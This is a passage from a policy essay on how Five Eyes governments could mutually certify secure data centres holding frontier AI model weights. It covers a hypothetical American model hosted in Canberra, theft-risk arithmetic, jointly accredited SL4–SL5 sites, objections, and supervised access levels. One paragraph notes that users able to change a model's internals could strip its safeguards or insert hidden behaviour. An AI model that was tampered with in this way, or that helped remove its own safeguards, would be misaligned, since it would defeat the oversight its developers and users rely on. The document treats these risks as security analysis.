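Mutual recognition would let a site in one country hold another country's models after a single inspection. SL3 suits mutual recognition better than the higher levels do because it defends against criminals, industrial spies and insiders, whose methods assessors can mostly discuss in public. The five states have also been more willing to accept foreign tests of ordinary products than of equipment that protects secrets.

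A joint committee would write the standard, perhaps starting from RAND's 262 controls. The standard would also have to specify the tests, since assessors relying on their own judgment can reach different results from the same list. Each country would license assessors, review their reports and issue certificates for sites on its territory.

The other four would accept those certificates for models that need SL3. A certificate would not cover classified information, oblige a developer to supply a model or replace an export licence. After a breach, the site would have to tell its national authority and the model's owner within, say, 24 hours. The authority would suspend the certificate and warn the partners, who could stop recognising it themselves if they thought the authority was acting too slowly.

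Each country would first need a scheme good enough for the others to recognise. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear, chemicals and health care, and sets out four options for AI. The last column of the table is an inference about how an ally could use each option.

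| Option for the United States | Who checks | Penalty for failure | What an ally could recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | Government inspectors and testers | Graduated penalties, up to suspension of operations | A regulator's approval |
| Authorisation for federal use | Third-party assessors | Loss of the authorisation | A federal authorisation, for suppliers that opt in |
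| Industry certification | Third-party auditors and an industry committee | Loss of the certificate | A private certificate |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody, against a common standard | None | The company's word |

Mitch and colleagues expect mandatory standards to give the most security and impose the greatest costs. Authorisation for federal use might be easier to arrange soon, because their version relies on procurement rules instead of a new law and extends FedRAMP, which already has recognised assessors. But authorisation would not cover developers that did not want federal business.

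Mitch and colleagues also found that these systems work less well if leadership, security requirements, verification or enforcement is weak. Under mutual recognition, each of the five states would provide most of these for itself. A country could therefore apply the common tests carefully and still be a poor partner because its authority lacked the power to suspend a failing site.

According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the United States and the European Union have committed to pursue a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. If they conclude that agreement, the Five Eyes could copy its procedures for resolving disputes over foreign tests.

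### An American model in an Australian data centre

Suppose an American developer wants to place a closed model in a commercial data centre in Canberra, where an Australian agency will use it to look for flaws in government software. The agency's data is classified PROTECTED. The procedure below illustrates mutual recognition and does not describe current Australian or American rules.

The weights belong to a company, so they arrive without a government classification. The contract instead gives them a handling label that requires SL3, names the Canberra site and the agency as the only holder and user, and forbids further transfer. The agency's own data keeps its Australian marking. If the agency trains the model further on PROTECTED files, the new weights may reveal some of that data. Australia could not then show the new weights file to the developer, even though the developer would own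 much of it. The agency could avoid this by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing its changes in a separate add-on file marked PROTECTED.

Twelve people at the data centre can reach the servers or the encryption keys. Australia vets them, and the developer accepts the results because it could not investigate them properly from California. American engineers who service the model remotely may see PROTECTED data, so Australia must in turn either accept their American vetting or have cleared staff watch every session. A contractor whom neither country has vetted can repair the cooling system under escort but cannot work on the servers.

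The developer encrypts the weights before they leave the United States and sends the key separately. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes about 13 minutes to arrive over a link that carries 10 billion bits a second. A thief could send the weights out over it just as quickly, so the site disconnects that link after delivery and keeps a much slower one for prompts and answers. American rules for national security systems and Australian guidance both favour ML-KEM-1024 for establishing keys, so the two sides should be able to find compatible equipment.

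The servers receive the key only after proving that they are running approved software. The contract must specify who controls the key's release. If the developer does, it can withhold the key the next time the servers restart. That helps protect the model, but it also lets the developer, or an American official with authority over the developer, shut down an Australian government service.

An assessor licensed by Australia then tests the building, computers, backups and remote connections against the common list. The Australian authority reviews the assessor's report and issues a one-year certificate, which the United States accepts without sending inspectors. The certificate covers only the security of the weights, so the agency's authorising officer must still decide whether the system may handle PROTECTED data.

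Australia could encourage other data centres to seek certificates. The Ministerial Council on Trade and Investment's *Communique* reports that in March 2026 the government released its expectations of data centre and AI infrastructure developers, to attract investment that fits the national interest. The government could use a later edition of these expectations to ask developers that plan to hold foreign weights to meet the common standard.

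Export permission is a separate problem. The United States stopped enforcing its general licence requirement for closed weights in May 2025 and has since rescinded it. But the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed that the Commerce Department can still require a licence for a particular model at short notice. The certificate would be much more useful if the United States promised to treat recognised sites as meeting the security conditions of any future licence. Australia would also want notice of a cut-off, say 30 days, except in an emergency. The United States has announced neither commitment.

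The arrangement could end because the contract expires, the certificate lapses or the United States withdraws permission. The operator would then stop the model, destroy the keys and delete every copy, and an assessor would check the backups. The agency would keep its add-on file, but the file would probably not work with a different model. If nobody suspected a theft, it would therefore be reasonable to give the agency 90 days to find a replacement. After a breach, the operator would have to stop the model immediately.

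### Why the weakest site matters

Suppose the developer places the same weights at five sites, one in each country, and each site has an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of a theft in any year. The chance that all five sites avoid a theft that year is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one theft is 9.6%. One theft is enough to lose the model, because every site holds a complete copy.

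| Yearly theft risk | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| 2% at all five sites | 9.6% |
| 2% at four sites and 10% at one | 17.0% |
| 1% at four sites and 10% at one | 13.5% |
| 2% at four sites and 5% at one | 12.4% |
| 2% at four sites, with the fifth closed | 7.8% |

Halving the risk at the weak site lowers the overall risk more than halving it at all four of the others. So the partners would sometimes do better to pay for another country's guards and engineers than to improve their own sites. Closing the weak site would lower the risk further, but the country that relies on it would need another way to use the model.

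Weights can leak even when they are shared only with approved recipients. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected outside researchers. Hurel and colleagues recount that the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it.

### Jointly accredited sites at SL4 or SL5

The partners could limit the number of copies by keeping their most dangerous models at a few very secure sites. A joint board would write the standard, using the SL5 draft and secret requirements from national agencies. It would send its own inspectors, unlike the board that exchanges certificates for the Five Eyes test network. Every government with weights or users at a site would have to approve the site, and any of them could order it to stop after a suspected breach. Investigators would then check the other sites for the same weakness.

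American proposals already describe much of the work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends a national programme led by the White House's security and science offices. Defence, energy and AI-testing agencies would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. The defence or energy department would then support small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch. In an emergency, such a site could also house a model whose importance became clear only after training.

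Full-scale construction would follow. The government would own the sites and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does its national laboratories. Nevo expects this to cost tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign state might, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins, deception and an insider's credentials. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

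The programme's purpose is to have the necessary tools ready, even if developers do not use them all at once. The SL5 Task Force has a similar aim. In 2026, IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, also recommended that defence and intelligence agencies help write consensus guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

These plans concentrate on American laboratories and facilities, but other proposals also involve other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes four possible institutions for governing and developing frontier AI, including a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, calls for a public-private partnership at home and overlapping circles of cooperation abroad. Either kind of partnership could own or fund the jointly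 accredited sites.

An allied programme could begin with one pilot site in Britain, running one American model for users from both countries. American and British inspectors would test the site together and agree on how to shut it down. Other governments could join once they had sent inspectors. Progress would be slow because each government could delay approval. The site would also become an obvious target. But a joint team would see test results that a national certificate leaves out, which matters more as attackers become more capable.

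### Objections and replies

Governments largely own the secrets they exchange, but companies own frontier weights and may refuse to follow a government standard. Governments can require a certificate for contracts, as the Pentagon may soon do, or for exports. Nevo argues that companies will not invest enough in security on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind less cautious rivals. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. A common requirement would reduce the disadvantage of spending more on security, although a company could still decide that the Australian market was too small to justify the expense.

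Foreign staff are harder to vet, because laboratories recruit worldwide and no country can check every applicant's history. A common standard could set the required checks for each job instead of banning nationalities. If investigators could not verify someone's history, that person might work on the product but not handle the keys. Stricter screening may also require changes to employment law, for which Nevo cites American nuclear regulation as a precedent. The five governments would still have to decide whether a permanent resident from a sixth country could hold one of the most sensitive jobs.

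Some of the best information about attackers is secret, so an assessor working from a public list may test a site against outdated methods. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* urges the US government to share intelligence and security expertise with AI companies. Cleared officials from the five states could go further and turn what they know into new public controls without revealing how they learned it. This would probably be enough for SL3. At SL4 and SL5 the secret details matter more, so inspectors and some company staff would need clearances.

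A common standard might simply put an allied name on American demands. Five US companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, calls European doubts about dependence on the United States "neither irrational nor hostile", and the other four Five Eyes states have similar grounds for concern. A joint committee would give them a vote on the standard but no control over the supply of computing power.

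Allies have some influence. British officials say many countries want to learn from AISI's testing, and Britain plans to work with other middle powers while staying close to Washington. Britain would have more say in a joint committee if the United States also found its expertise useful.

Cost will exclude some sites. New Zealand is unlikely to build an SL5 data centre for a few users, but it could share a partner's site. RUSI also warns that concern about frontier AI may divert attention from basic protections, such as secure sign-in and resistance to phishing. Governments should therefore require the higher levels only for models whose theft would do unusual harm. Sytsma (2026) concludes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI capabilities but may not contain them permanently. Governments should likewise judge a secure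 site partly by how long it would delay a rival.

AI systems also change too often for a certificate tied to one software version, a problem that already affects product certificates. Assessors could instead certify the site and its procedure for making changes. A new building, key system or outgoing data link would require a new inspection, but a routine security fix would not. The federal-use and industry options that Mitch and colleagues describe combine periodic audits with regular vulnerability scans, and the scans could reveal some problems between inspections.

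The partners might also copy one flaw to every site, as happened with the Combined Cipher Machine. In the example of five sites with a 2% risk each, the chance of losing all five in one year would be about three in a billion if failures were independent. If the whole risk came from one flaw that opened every site, the chance would be 2%. A shared flaw would matter most if each site held a different model, because the partners could lose all of them together. The standard should therefore specify the results required and allow different equipment, even though this makes inspections more expensive.

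### Supervised access instead of a transfer

An ally can avoid many of these problems by using a model on the developer's computers. Hurel and colleagues examine how to do this safely, based on three workshops held in late 2025 and contributions from 39 experts. Their work covers private evaluators of closed models, not governments, and had support from Google, which develops such models. Its three access levels could still help governments specify what they need:

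- At AL1, users send prompts and see the answers, with little information about how the model works.
- At AL2, they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words, and may be able to train it further.
- At AL3, they can examine the weights, the training data and the model's internal calculations.

Under AL3, a developer could let a British tester examine the weights without sending them out. The tester would work in an environment that blocks exports, while the developer recorded the session and set the login to expire automatically. RUSI's researchers recommend all three controls. This arrangement seems particularly suited to testing institutes, because they usually need deep access for a limited time. AISI already has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models.

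Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft under supervised access as medium when users can only query a model, since users can train a copy on its answers, and high when they can read its internals. Letting users change the internals is the most dangerous overall, because an attacker could remove safeguards or insert hidden behaviour. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative, so a government should not treat them as measured probabilities.

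Stolen logins are another danger. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies connect to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to copy large amounts of data. A thief could similarly use an allied agency's login to get into the developer's systems, so the developer would depend partly on that agency's security even though the weights never moved.

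AL1 would be enough for the Canberra agency to search software for flaws. Nobody would have to certify an Australian site for the weights, and the developer could stop misuse quickly. But the agency would have to send government code to California, along with clues about flaws it had not yet fixed. Australia would therefore want assurance about the American data centre, so one country would still need to recognise the other's security assessments, but in this case Australia would rely on American ones.

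The European Union is also working on supervised access. The German Marshall Fund reports that, under a July 2026 plan, the European Commission aims to create structured, secure access to advanced AI systems. In May, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for such access, so the Five Eyes could include access levels in their common vocabulary before separate systems become established.

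Supervised access would not have protected allies in June 2026, when American users and foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's two models at the same time. An agency that has to keep operating during such a dispute, or on a network with no outside connection, needs a model on its own computers. If no developer will supply the weights of its best model, the agency may have to use a less capable one that anyone can download.
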